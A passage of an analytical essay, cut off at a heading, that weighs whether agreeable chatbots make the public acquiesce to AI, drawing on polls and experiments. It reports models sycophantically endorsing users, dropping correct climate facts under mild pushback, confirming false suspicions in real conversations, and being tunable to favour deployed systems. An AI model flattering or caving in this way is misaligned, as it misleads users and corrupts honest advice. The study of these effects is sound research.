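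The economists sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies to see whether the industry was becoming more or less sycophantic. Every model raised more considerations for the user's side than against it. About two thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the more agreeable version. Among models released since 2024, sycophancy trended slightly upward, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from no trend. If it continued, an average model would take about ten years to become as agreeable as that version, which didn't push people further apart.

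That survey dates from spring 2026 and covers only first replies, so it leaves out newer models and what happens later in a long conversation. Its results also reflect what companies have chosen to do. The economists doubled the ordinary chatbot's tilt towards the user by adding a short passage to its instructions, and any company that wanted a more agreeable product could quickly do the same.

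## Whether the views being strengthened are complacent ones

The argument's fourth premise is the most open to challenge. An agreeable chatbot also agrees with people who are worried about AI, so the argument works only if complacent views are common or something makes the reinforcement favour inaction. In repeated polls about AI, most answers have been pessimistic.

### What people think of AI

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right, and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Roughly eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

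Answers like these depend on the wording, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of random samples. All five found more people negative about AI than positive. When Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37 per cent chose it, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good". If agreement pushes people further the way they already lean, it would currently make far more Americans angry about AI than blissful about it.

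But people can be pessimistic about AI and still think nothing needs doing about it, so a question about regulation comes closer to measuring complacency. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 per cent said about the right amount and 8 per cent said too much. By that measure, about three in ten Americans are complacent. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports that in an earlier round of the survey, even among those who expected AI to have a very positive impact, 43 per cent said there was too little regulation.

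These figures may understate complacency about particular systems. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57 per cent of people in the Ipsos survey called AI bad for society, but 50 per cent called it good for them personally. Someone could dread what AI will do to the country but see nothing wrong with the software that sets her own shifts. She would count as worried in every poll above but still wouldn't send in the form about the shift software.

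The premise also looks better in some other countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds almost as many people excited about AI as nervous, and many who are both. The British are gloomier. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62 per cent say AI products make them nervous, compared with an average of 50 per cent, and 29 per cent say they are excited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and trust their own governments the most to regulate it. The clerk holds similar views, so an agreeable chatbot would have many more users like her there than in the United States.

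Americans have also become more worried about AI since chatbots arrived, which is a problem for the view that chatbots keep them calm. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who are more concerned than excited rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years. Their views have changed little since, which could mean that something is keeping them stable or that nothing is influencing them. Among adults under 30, concern has kept rising and is now at 55 per cent.

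### Whether heavy users are less worried

If talking to chatbots made people complacent, those who talk to them most should worry least. The Annenberg survey classed people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month as heavy users, and those who had used it once to a few times as light users.

| Answer, June–July 2026 | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
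| AI will be good for the US | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for the US | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Opposed to new data centres nearby | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users of AI are much more hopeful about it overall than non-users, but just as worried about jobs and privacy. They seem to see more benefits to set against the harms. For example, 44 per cent of heavy users expect AI to improve education, against 14 per cent of non-users. Heavy users are also about twice as likely as non-users to think, as the clerk does, that regulation is about right, though most heavy users want more.

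Part of this pattern must be selection (people who like AI choose to use it), but the rest could be an effect of use. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* report similar gaps between users and non-users, but they can't separate the two explanations either. Comparisons between countries point the other way. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. That comparison is also confounded, because wealthy countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides AI use.

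Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in February or March and again in the summer, and the results show signs of selection. The share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent. Among these non-users, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country rose from 46 to 54 per cent, while among heavy users it fell from 34 to 29 per cent. Opinion in the whole sample hardly changed.

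If worried people stopped using AI, that would produce figures like these even if nobody changed their mind. For example, if 34 of 100 heavy users are worried and ten of those 34 stop using AI, 24 of the remaining 90 are worried, or 27 per cent, and heavy users appear less worried than before. The non-user groups were small, at 195 and 253 people, so chance may account for much of the change. Annenberg did not publish individual changes of opinion by level of use, which would help to show whether people changed their minds.

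The survey does show views changing quickly on one question, with opposition to new data centres nearby rising from 49 to 61 per cent in those few months. It rose by 12 points among both heavy and light users and by 11 among non-users. If frequent conversations with a chatbot kept people from turning against the AI industry, opposition should have risen less among heavy users. Some hostile people may have dropped out of the heavy group, but that would have made the group's rise smaller. Perhaps hardly anyone discusses data centres with a chatbot, or perhaps chatbots agreed with people's new opinions as readily as with their old ones.

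### From worry to objection

Complacent views are a minority position in the United States, so the simplest version of the premise, that reinforcement mostly strengthens complacent views, fails there. Reinforcement could still lead to acquiescence if agreement means fewer worried people act.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 1,000 people, 600 are worried about AI, and 5 per cent of those do something about it, such as writing to an official or turning up at a meeting. That makes 30 objectors. Suppose that an agreeable chatbot leaves all 600 exactly as worried as before:

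- If agreement emboldens them and 6 per cent act, there are 36 objectors.
- If feeling heard is enough for some of them and 4 per cent act, there are 24.

A survey of opinions would give the same result in both cases. If the action rate stayed at 5 per cent, 120 of the 600 would have to stop worrying for the number of objectors to also fall by six.

With the same numbers, a chatbot that holds people's views in place makes little difference to how many object. Suppose that without a chatbot a tenth of each side would have changed their minds over the year. Sixty of the 600 worried people would have calmed down and 40 of the 400 contented ones would have become worried, leaving 580 worried people and, at an action rate of 5 per cent, 29 objectors. With a chatbot that kept everyone's views the same, there would be 600 worried people and 30 objectors. Even-handed reinforcement therefore slightly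 increases objection when most of the public is worried, but a fall in the action rate from 5 per cent to 4.8 would cancel the increase.

The rate could plausibly move either way. Someone who has become more certain of a view may be more willing to state it in public. Or the conversation may replace action, as Lazarsfeld and Merton thought the news did, an effect they called the "narcotizing dysfunction". The surveys above asked people what they thought of AI, but not whether they had ever objected to it.

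Some people who worry about AI may also think they can do little about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the pollsters' reporters that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night and taking his job, and that he had no way to control it. A chatbot that agreed with everything he said would strengthen both his fear and his sense of helplessness. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ScienceBlog that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do". If he is right, many worried people are passive about what to do next, and a chatbot's agreement could reinforce that too.

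This version of the premise seems more promising than the one about contented people like the clerk. It requires resignation or waiting to be common among worried people, which is plausible, but the examples of one truck driver and one professor can't establish that. A chatbot that answered the question "What can I do?" might also weaken the premise, since a list of hearings and addresses is easy to produce.

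### A lean towards whatever already exists

If chatbots were biased toward the status quo, that would also shift the balance between contented and worried users. The best evidence of such a bias is *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a 2026 paper in *Environmental Research Communications* by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada.

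ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of prompts that present the same trade-off between birds and emissions. In one, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1 per cent, and the chatbot advises against it. In the other, the staffer says that the pause is already policy and asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

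The researchers wrote 24 scenarios like this, which set emissions cuts against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off in each scenario from 1% to 100% in one-point steps and presented every version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which gave 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. Another AI model sorted the 28,800 answers by whether they favoured going ahead, favoured backing out or were unclear, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

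The chatbots favoured going ahead with a plan about 70 per cent of the time when it already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2 per cent of the variation, and two newer models behaved the same way. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) adds that the preference for existing plans appeared whether the existing policy helped or hurt the climate, so it can't be a political preference. The magazine also says that chatbots were 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping an existing policy, but 7.5 is a ratio of odds, and in terms of probability they were about twice as likely.

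The lean was weaker or absent outside policy. Recipes and home heating advice showed no strong sign of it. Chatbots recommended an electric car about four times as often to users who said they had owned one, but Wynes and his colleagues treat that result as tentative, and sycophancy could explain it just as well.

A second study suggests a different cause for the policy results. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that language models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question made "yes" the equivalent answer. A tendency to answer "no" would favour the status quo whether someone asked about introducing a policy or repealing one. Asking whether to keep the policy would distinguish this tendency from a preference for the status quo, which would produce a "yes".

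The lean towards the status quo doesn't always favour AI. If a county official asks whether to replace caseworkers with an AI system, the caseworkers are the status quo and the chatbot will probably advise caution. A year after the switch, when someone asks whether to bring the caseworkers back, the AI system is the status quo. An official who switches without asking therefore avoids the advice to be cautious, and the lean then protects the decision. It also favours the overtime system, because the clerk only hears about that system once it is running. A new law to regulate AI is also a change, so a chatbot with this lean would be unenthusiastic about it, even though 68 per cent of Americans say they want one.

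Some users can push past a chatbot's preference for the status quo. In November 2026, University College London researchers working for UNESCO reported that all 15 models in one experiment eventually dropped correct climate facts when users kept disputing them. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, eight in ten of the shifts to a wrong answer came at the first mild pushback. A chatbot that gives up established science that easily would presumably stop favouring the county's software too. The neighbour who voices their fury will get agreement, but someone who asks a neutral question and accepts the answer is more likely to get one that favours the status quo, and may take it for impartial advice.

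The lean is therefore a real but narrow asymmetry. Wynes and his colleagues measured chatbots' answers, and nobody yet knows how many people in offices or council chambers act on such answers.

### When doing nothing decides the matter

Even if chatbots favoured neither side and made contented and worried people equally sure of their views, the contented would still have an advantage. The clerk's employer could install the overtime system without anyone's permission, so an employee who is content with it can do nothing and get the outcome she likes. A worried employee has to find allies, agree with them on a demand and press it. If both sides hold strong opinions but neither organises, the system keeps running.

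This doesn't show that chatbots cause acquiescence, because the employer had the same advantage before anyone at the firm talked to one. Reinforcement would also have to make organising harder, which it might do by strengthening the reasons that divide people who want the same thing. The AP-NORC poll found that Democrats and Republicans both care about protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but that Democrats put more weight on the environment and Republicans on growth and competing with China. A chatbot that gave each user the reasons they already favoured could leave a Democrat and a Republican both convinced that AI needs regulating but less able to agree on a bill. That is speculation, but researchers could test it by asking people after such conversations which compromises they would accept.

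Doing nothing doesn't always favour AI, either. A company usually needs planning permission to build a data centre, so it can't build if the council takes no decision. Residents can see the proposed site on a map and attend a hearing, whereas there is rarely a hearing about software like the clerk's overtime system. This may help explain why opposition to data centres rose so fast and why, as the Los Angeles Times reports, they became a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections.

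### People without a settled view

Agreement can't strengthen an opinion that someone doesn't have, which is why Klapper made an exception for new issues. A fair number of Americans have no opinion on questions about AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 16 per cent unsure about the pace. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), 13 per cent were unsure how AI would affect society and 19 per cent how it would affect them. Others give an answer but don't hold it firmly. Annenberg compared the same people's answers in spring and summer and found a correlation of 0.64 on AI's impact on the country, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Part of the gap is ordinary survey noise, but many people must have changed their views.

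The clerk's brother, who trusts large firms and dislikes fuss, is a case of this kind. He reads that the county may scrap its benefits system and asks a chatbot whether it should. The chatbot, which leans toward the status quo, tells him that the system is worth keeping, with some improvements, and he now has an opinion. This is activation, because the opinion suits leanings he already had. If he'd had none, the chatbot would have created the opinion outright.

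Next month he mentions his opinion to the chatbot, and it agrees. From then on it can reinforce a view that it helped to form. The argument still holds if we replace "reinforcement" with "activation or creation, followed by reinforcement", and for a new subject like AI this version is more believable than the original. But it depends on what the first answer says, and a chatbot that began with the known failures of such systems would start him toward the opposite view.

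There is also a practical limit, because the people most open to a first impression are disproportionately those who don't talk to chatbots. In the Annenberg survey, 15 per cent of non-users were unsure about AI's effect on the country, compared with 5 per cent of heavy users.

### The Financial Times analysis

Some people think chatbots pull users towards the middle rather than reinforce their existing views. In a March 2026 Financial Times article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch argued that social media amplify radical voices while chatbots nudge people towards moderate and expert opinion. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that he compared chatbots with radio and television, which gave experts and elites most of the airtime because few others could afford to broadcast.

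infoLibre's *La IA que te da la razón (aunque no la tengas)* explains how he tested the idea. He took tens of thousands of answers from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American political beliefs, and used them to build thousands of simulated users, with a language model playing each one. They discussed 61 political and social topics with the main chatbots. Every chatbot drew them away from the extremes, Grok towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. Burn-Murdoch reported that this held even when he allowed for sycophancy.

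No real person changed their mind in this analysis, and the method made moderation hard to avoid. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), pointed out that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final position as an average, with a weight of 80 per cent on the user's starting view and 20 per cent on the chatbot's answer:

final position = 0.8 × user's view + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Consider a critic who starts at −3 and an enthusiast who starts at +3, the two ends of the scale. If the chatbot answers 0 to both, the formula puts them at −2.4 and +2.4. If it is sycophantic and answers −2 to the critic and +2 to the enthusiast, they finish at −2.8 and +2.8, still closer together than they started. The formula can make a user more extreme only if the chatbot takes a more extreme position than the user. It also has no term for certainty. Rosen-Birch adds that the persuasion research Burn-Murdoch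 cited for his weights tested chatbots that had been instructed to persuade people, unlike ordinary chatbots.

The analysis does measure where chatbots' answers fall, and other tests partly agree with it. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues before the Swedish election. All the models except Grok usually came out near the middle of Swedish politics. In June the Washington Post got more mixed results. *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Western Journal, reports that 80 per cent of ChatGPT's answers leaned left, while 93 per cent of Gemini's gave both sides. The Post had asked for answers of only 30 words, according to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), and that leaves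 little room for a second view.

Conlon and Schwardmann's thirty decisions provide better evidence that real people converge, at least on some questions. So the Financial Times may have reached a roughly correct conclusion, even though its method couldn't have shown that conclusion to be wrong. How much this convergence matters also depends on what people would otherwise be doing, as Tappin (2026) argues about the effects of chatbots generally in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* An hour with a chatbot might moderate someone who would have spent it on social media, but make no difference to someone who would have spent it talking to a level-headed sister.

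### Moderation and acquiescence

If chatbots do moderate their users, that can count against the claim about acquiescence, because the clerk's view would change. The mainstream view of AI is a worried one, so a chatbot that pulled her towards it would tell her that most people think AI is moving too fast and want more regulation. She might then start asking who checks the county's system. A chatbot that followed expert opinion instead could pull her the other way, if those experts were more hopeful than the public.

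On the other reading, moderation itself produces acquiescence. People who go to meetings and organise petitions tend to feel strongly, and a chatbot that shows them the other side may leave them still worried, but not enough to take part. As infoLibre points out, a pull towards the centre also requires someone to have decided where the centre is. If it is roughly what governments and companies are already doing, moving people towards it makes them more accepting of those plans.

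Suppose the 600 worried people in the earlier example divide into three groups of 200, who are strongly, moderately and mildly worried, and that 10, 4 and 1 per cent of these groups act. That gives 20, 8 and 2 objectors, or 30 in total as before. If chatbots make 60 of the strongly worried people only moderately worried, the total falls to about 26, although all 600 are still worried. Suppose chatbots also make 60 contented people mildly worried. If 1 per cent of them act, that adds less than one objector. Equal movement from both sides therefore reduces objection, because nearly all the objectors started at the worried end.

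The result depends on action rising steeply with strength of feeling. A softer opinion of AI in general may make little difference to people who act because of something that has happened to them, such as a rejected claim or a new data centre near their home. The critics' views also get weaker in this version, so even if the public acquiesced without anyone being converted, reinforcement would not be the reason.

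## Whether trust in an agreeable AI turns into deference

The clerk's neighbour thinks the county's benefits system is a disgrace, and a chatbot that agrees with him won't make him like it more. But after a year of agreement, he may regard the chatbot as a sensible adviser. Suppose the county then announces an AI system for assessing property tax. He has never thought about property tax, so he asks the chatbot, which says the plan looks sound, and he lets the matter drop. The argument's fifth premise, that trust in an agreeable AI turns into deference, would explain how people who aren't complacent about AI could still acquiesce to it.

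A chatbot's agreement leads to deference only if it raises people's trust in the chatbot and that trust makes them accept answers they would otherwise have questioned. Several experiments have measured how agreement affects trust, but hardly any have measured how that trust affects what people accept.

### How often AI sides with its users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49 per cent more often than people, and Stanford University (2026) repeats the figure, but the 49 is a gap in percentage points. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for about 3,000 requests for personal advice. Among answers that took a clear side, people endorsed the user 39 per cent of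 the time and the models averaged 87 per cent, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the rate. The Decoder also reports the differences in the published chart as percentage points, with models between 38 and 55 points above people.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The figure of 49 is probably an average of the gaps on these two sets of questions.

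Most answers to the advice questions took no clear side, and the headline figure leaves them out. If we count every answer, people explicitly endorsed the user in 12 per cent and the models in 11 to 40 per cent, so a couple of models endorsed the user no more often than people did. But every model openly disapproved less often than people, in at most about 7 per cent of answers compared with 19 per cent.

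### What agreement does to trust

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified.

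| Effect of support compared with criticism | Imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | up 43% to 62% | up 25% |
| Willingness to make amends | down 21% to 28% | down 10% |

In the experiments that compared only AI replies, people whom the AI supported trusted it 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Whether the AI wrote like a friend or like a machine made no difference to their views of the quarrel.

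These figures compare support with outright criticism, so it is unclear whether support raised trust or criticism lowered it. The researchers did not include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found signs that criticism from an AI lowers trust more than extra agreement raises it. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One was an ordinary version with no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. People trusted the accuracy-first version about half a point less than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, and trusted the sycophantic versions no more than the ordinary one. In separate tests, the ordinary version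 already agreed with users' stated views between 72 and 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral.

A company would therefore gain little trust by making an ordinary chatbot more agreeable, but it could lose some by making it blunter. Participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, whose answers went through a second step that removed affirming language. Over three weeks, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who talked to the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot's users also said more often that they would act on what it told them, but they were no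 more certain of their own perspectives than the neutral group. The researchers attributed the shift largely to people feeling understood, even though the chatbot didn't remember them from one conversation to the next.

This is the best evidence that agreement can make people rely on an AI without strengthening their opinions. However, the researchers chose topics in which people were considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. If an AI tells someone that her plan to end a friendship is reasonable, and she says she will follow its advice, she has only decided to do what she was already considering.

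In a shorter experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough. Drivers at the clerk's firm who felt this way might not find out that they all dislike the route software. But over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one did.

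### Trusting an AI that criticises AI

The experiment on self-driving cars that Conlon and Schwardmann cite comes closest to the claim about acquiescence, because it is about people's views on whether machines should take over a task from humans. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) chose self-driving cars because opinion on them was almost evenly split. They had 224 Americans discuss the topic with GPT-4o for about six minutes. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked what the participant thought. One version then agreed with the participant and gave supporting arguments, while another kept presenting both sides. Within each version, half of the chatbots also praised the participant.

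When the chatbots gave no praise, participants rated the agreeing one as more authentic than the balanced one, by 4.09 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. When the chatbots gave praise, participants rated the agreeing one as less authentic, by 3.55 to 4.03. Agreement also left people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. Sun and Wang estimated that both effects raised trust, but they inferred this from correlations between the ratings, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference in trust between the groups would be.

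One man who had talked to the plain agreeing chatbot said it agreed with him because he was making good points. People with doubts about driverless cars could come away with the same impression after an AI system confirms that AI drivers are risky, and they might trust that system more as a result. The neighbour could likewise trust a chatbot more because it agrees with his low opinion of the county's software.

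The unchanged average attitude to driverless cars combines supporters and critics, so if agreement had pushed the two groups apart, their movements would have cancelled out. The share of people who kept their original view or moved further in the same direction is more informative. It was 73 per cent with the plain agreeing chatbot and 57 per cent with the plain balanced one. The average change was slightly smaller with agreement, at 0.40 points against 0.45, which suggests that agreement mostly kept people's views as they were.

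This is how reinforcement should look under the counterfactual standard, and the topic is AI itself. But each group had only about 50 people, and by a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap this large nearly one time in ten. Sun and Wang treat the result as exploratory.

### What there is to defer to

A chatbot that always agrees is deferring to its user. If a user says that regulators are coping and the chatbot agrees, she can accept its answer without changing her view. Her deference to the chatbot has consequences only when it tells her something she didn't already think.

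The premise therefore needs two stages. A chatbot first earns a user's trust by agreeing with her, and later she accepts an answer she didn't supply because she trusts the chatbot. Ordinary chatbots could do this, since they sometimes disagree with users and also have to answer questions that don't hint at what the user thinks.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how agreement could earn that trust. Suppose the clerk thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be an expert, which answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, or a guesser, which gets half right. She is 80 per cent sure of each of her views.

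1. An expert would agree with her whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A guesser would agree with a probability of 0.5.
2. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the chatbot is an expert by 0.74 ÷ 0.5, or 1.48. After agreements on five unrelated questions, the odds have risen from even to about 7 to 1, and she is 88 per cent sure that she is talking to an expert.
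3. She now asks about something on which she has no view. Before the five agreements she would have given the chatbot's answer a 70 per cent chance of being right. Now she gives it 85 per cent.
4. Then the chatbot contradicts a view that she holds with 80 per cent confidence. Before the agreements she would have given its answer a 37 per cent chance and kept her view. Now she gives it 59 per cent and changes sides.

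The chatbot didn't need to know anything to earn this trust. It could have repeated her opinions back to her.

The clerk might also suspect that the chatbot is a yes-man that always agrees. Suppose she starts out thinking that this is as likely as each of the other two possibilities. After five agreements, she is 80 per cent sure that it is a yes-man. If a yes-man has to guess when she gives it no view to repeat, she would give the chatbot's answer to a fresh question only a 57 per cent chance of being right. But once it contradicts her, she knows that it can't be a yes-man. She then gives its answer a 59 per cent chance of being right, the same as before she had any suspicions. An occasional disagreement could therefore win over the users who are most alert to flattery.

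### Users who notice flattery

Some people do distrust an agreeable AI. In the experiment on driverless cars, 26 participants who had talked to the chatbot that both agreed with and praised them wrote that they were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a human yes-man. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described testing it with deliberately bad business ideas, rewording the same question, and comparing its answers with those of other chatbots. Some rewrote its instructions so that it would challenge them, and others stopped asking it for personal advice.

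Roughly 1.3 per cent of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust, about 8 per cent dealt with instructions for reducing flattery, and 10 per cent were positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour. These are rough keyword counts from a forum for people interested enough in ChatGPT to write about it. They show that some users notice the sycophancy, but not how many other users do.

Noticing flattery in one chatbot doesn't necessarily end deference either. One user, who had stopped trusting a chatbot that always agreed with him, described moving to Grok, which had called his offensive joke rude. He liked the honesty and, like the suspicious clerk, found a chatbot more credible when it disagreed with him.

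Distrust may also protect people less than it seems to. In one of their experiments on imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Similarly, Naveed and Fain found that people changed their opinion ratings in 36 per cent of discussions with the less trusted, accuracy-first version and 38 per cent with the ordinary one. Their confidence fell in 14 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4 per cent with the ordinary one.

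These results are a problem for the two-stage argument. If people respond to an AI they don't much trust about as readily as to one they do, a year of agreement adds little to its influence within any one conversation. Trust could still matter because it brings people back. The neighbour would not have asked the chatbot about property tax if he had stopped using it in March. Trust built up over a year may also work differently from the trust people report after a few minutes, but none of these experiments had a chatbot earn trust by agreeing and then take a different position.

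### Whether the second stage is conversion

In the fourth step of the calculation, the chatbot converted the clerk. The earlier agreement made her easier to convert, but a pollster who interviewed her before and after would still record the change. If deference only worked this way, it couldn't support the conclusion that acquiescence can happen without conversion.

The neighbour's case is different because he had no position on the tax system to give up. The chatbot persuaded him without converting him, by giving him a new opinion that went against his leanings. This isn't activation either, since anyone who knew his opinion of the benefits system would have expected him to oppose the tax system too.

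Deference can therefore work without converting people only on questions they haven't already answered. AI presents many of these, because each new system that a county or an employer installs raises a separate question that few people will have considered in advance. But this is Klapper's exception for new issues, and an argument that relies on it uses reinforcement only to explain why people listen to the chatbot in the first place.

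For deference to produce acquiescence, the chatbot's answers also have to favour letting the system through. The people themselves needn't be complacent. A bias towards the status quo would produce such answers only once the county had installed the system. A company or government could produce them at any time by changing the chatbot's instructions, and people who had learned to trust it might not notice.

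### Deference in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something close to deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. They wanted to find conversations in which a user risked coming away with false beliefs, letting the AI make moral judgments for her, or letting it decide what she did. They consider deference harmful if it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit her own values, but not in itself, because people sensibly defer to parents and doctors.

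Severe cases of each risk occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent of those on society and culture, and less than 1 per cent of those on software development, the largest category. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

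The AI usually contributed to false beliefs by confirming what users already thought, and seldom invented anything. Users brought a suspicion, asked whether they were crazy, and built on the reassurance they got. In the conversations about moral judgments, users more often followed the AI. They asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and they rarely argued with the answer. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favorably than conversations in general, so any deference didn't put them off.

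Both stages of the argument therefore seem to occur in real use, but often in different conversations. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the people an AI had agreed with earlier were the ones who later accepted its verdicts. They also couldn't tell what people would have done without the AI, since someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband might otherwise have deferred to her sister.

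The conversations also seldom showed what happened afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in about one conversation in 2,000, and signs that they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values in about one in 5,500. They found no signs that anyone had adopted a moral judgment at odds with their own values, but this would have shown up only if the person recognised it and said so in the same conversation. In a full year of ratings data, the risks became more common, especially from mid-2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the chatbot had changed or because different people had started leaving ratings.

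### Handing over tasks and decisions

A person can also let an AI act for her without adopting any of its opinions. Sharma and colleagues give an example that is like the clerk's consultation form. Someone who wants to protect a forest from developers is short of time, so she asks an AI to draft her public comment. She has the facts right and still values the forest, but if the draft misstates her position and she sends it anyway, officials will receive a view that isn't hers.

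She has handed the AI a task without deferring to it about the forest, because she never asked for its assessment. People hand over decisions in the same way when they let software choose an insurance policy or sort job applications. This is the most direct form of acquiescence, and people may do it even while thinking that the software is mediocre.

People delegate work to AI because it saves them time, so a blunt but competent system would serve them as well as a flattering one. Surveys showing that people delegate more and more to AI would be evidence of acquiescence, but not of the route through trust that the fifth premise describes. Trust becomes relevant when users stop checking what the AI gives them. In the Claude conversations, some people asked for messages to send to partners and relatives, sent them word for word and came back for the next one. A few regretted it, and one said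 of a message, "it wasn't me".

Handing over the work can also produce objections that no one would otherwise have made. If every part-timer at the clerk's firm had a chatbot write a reply to the consultation, the employer would have many complaints to answer, though they might all make the same three points and leave out whatever the chatbot missed.

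## What evidence would test the claim

If a survey found that people who use agreeable chatbots object to AI less than others do, the result would fit the claim about acquiescence, but it would fit other explanations equally well. The chatbots might have persuaded people to drop their objections. The users might have decided long ago that objecting is useless, or they might have had no formal way to object, such as a form or a hearing. Contented people may also like chatbots more.

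Random assignment rules out the last possibility. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Someone who looked only at usage might have blamed the chatbot for loneliness that preceded the heavier use. The other explanations are harder to rule out, and they determine what a trial has to measure.

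### Persuasion

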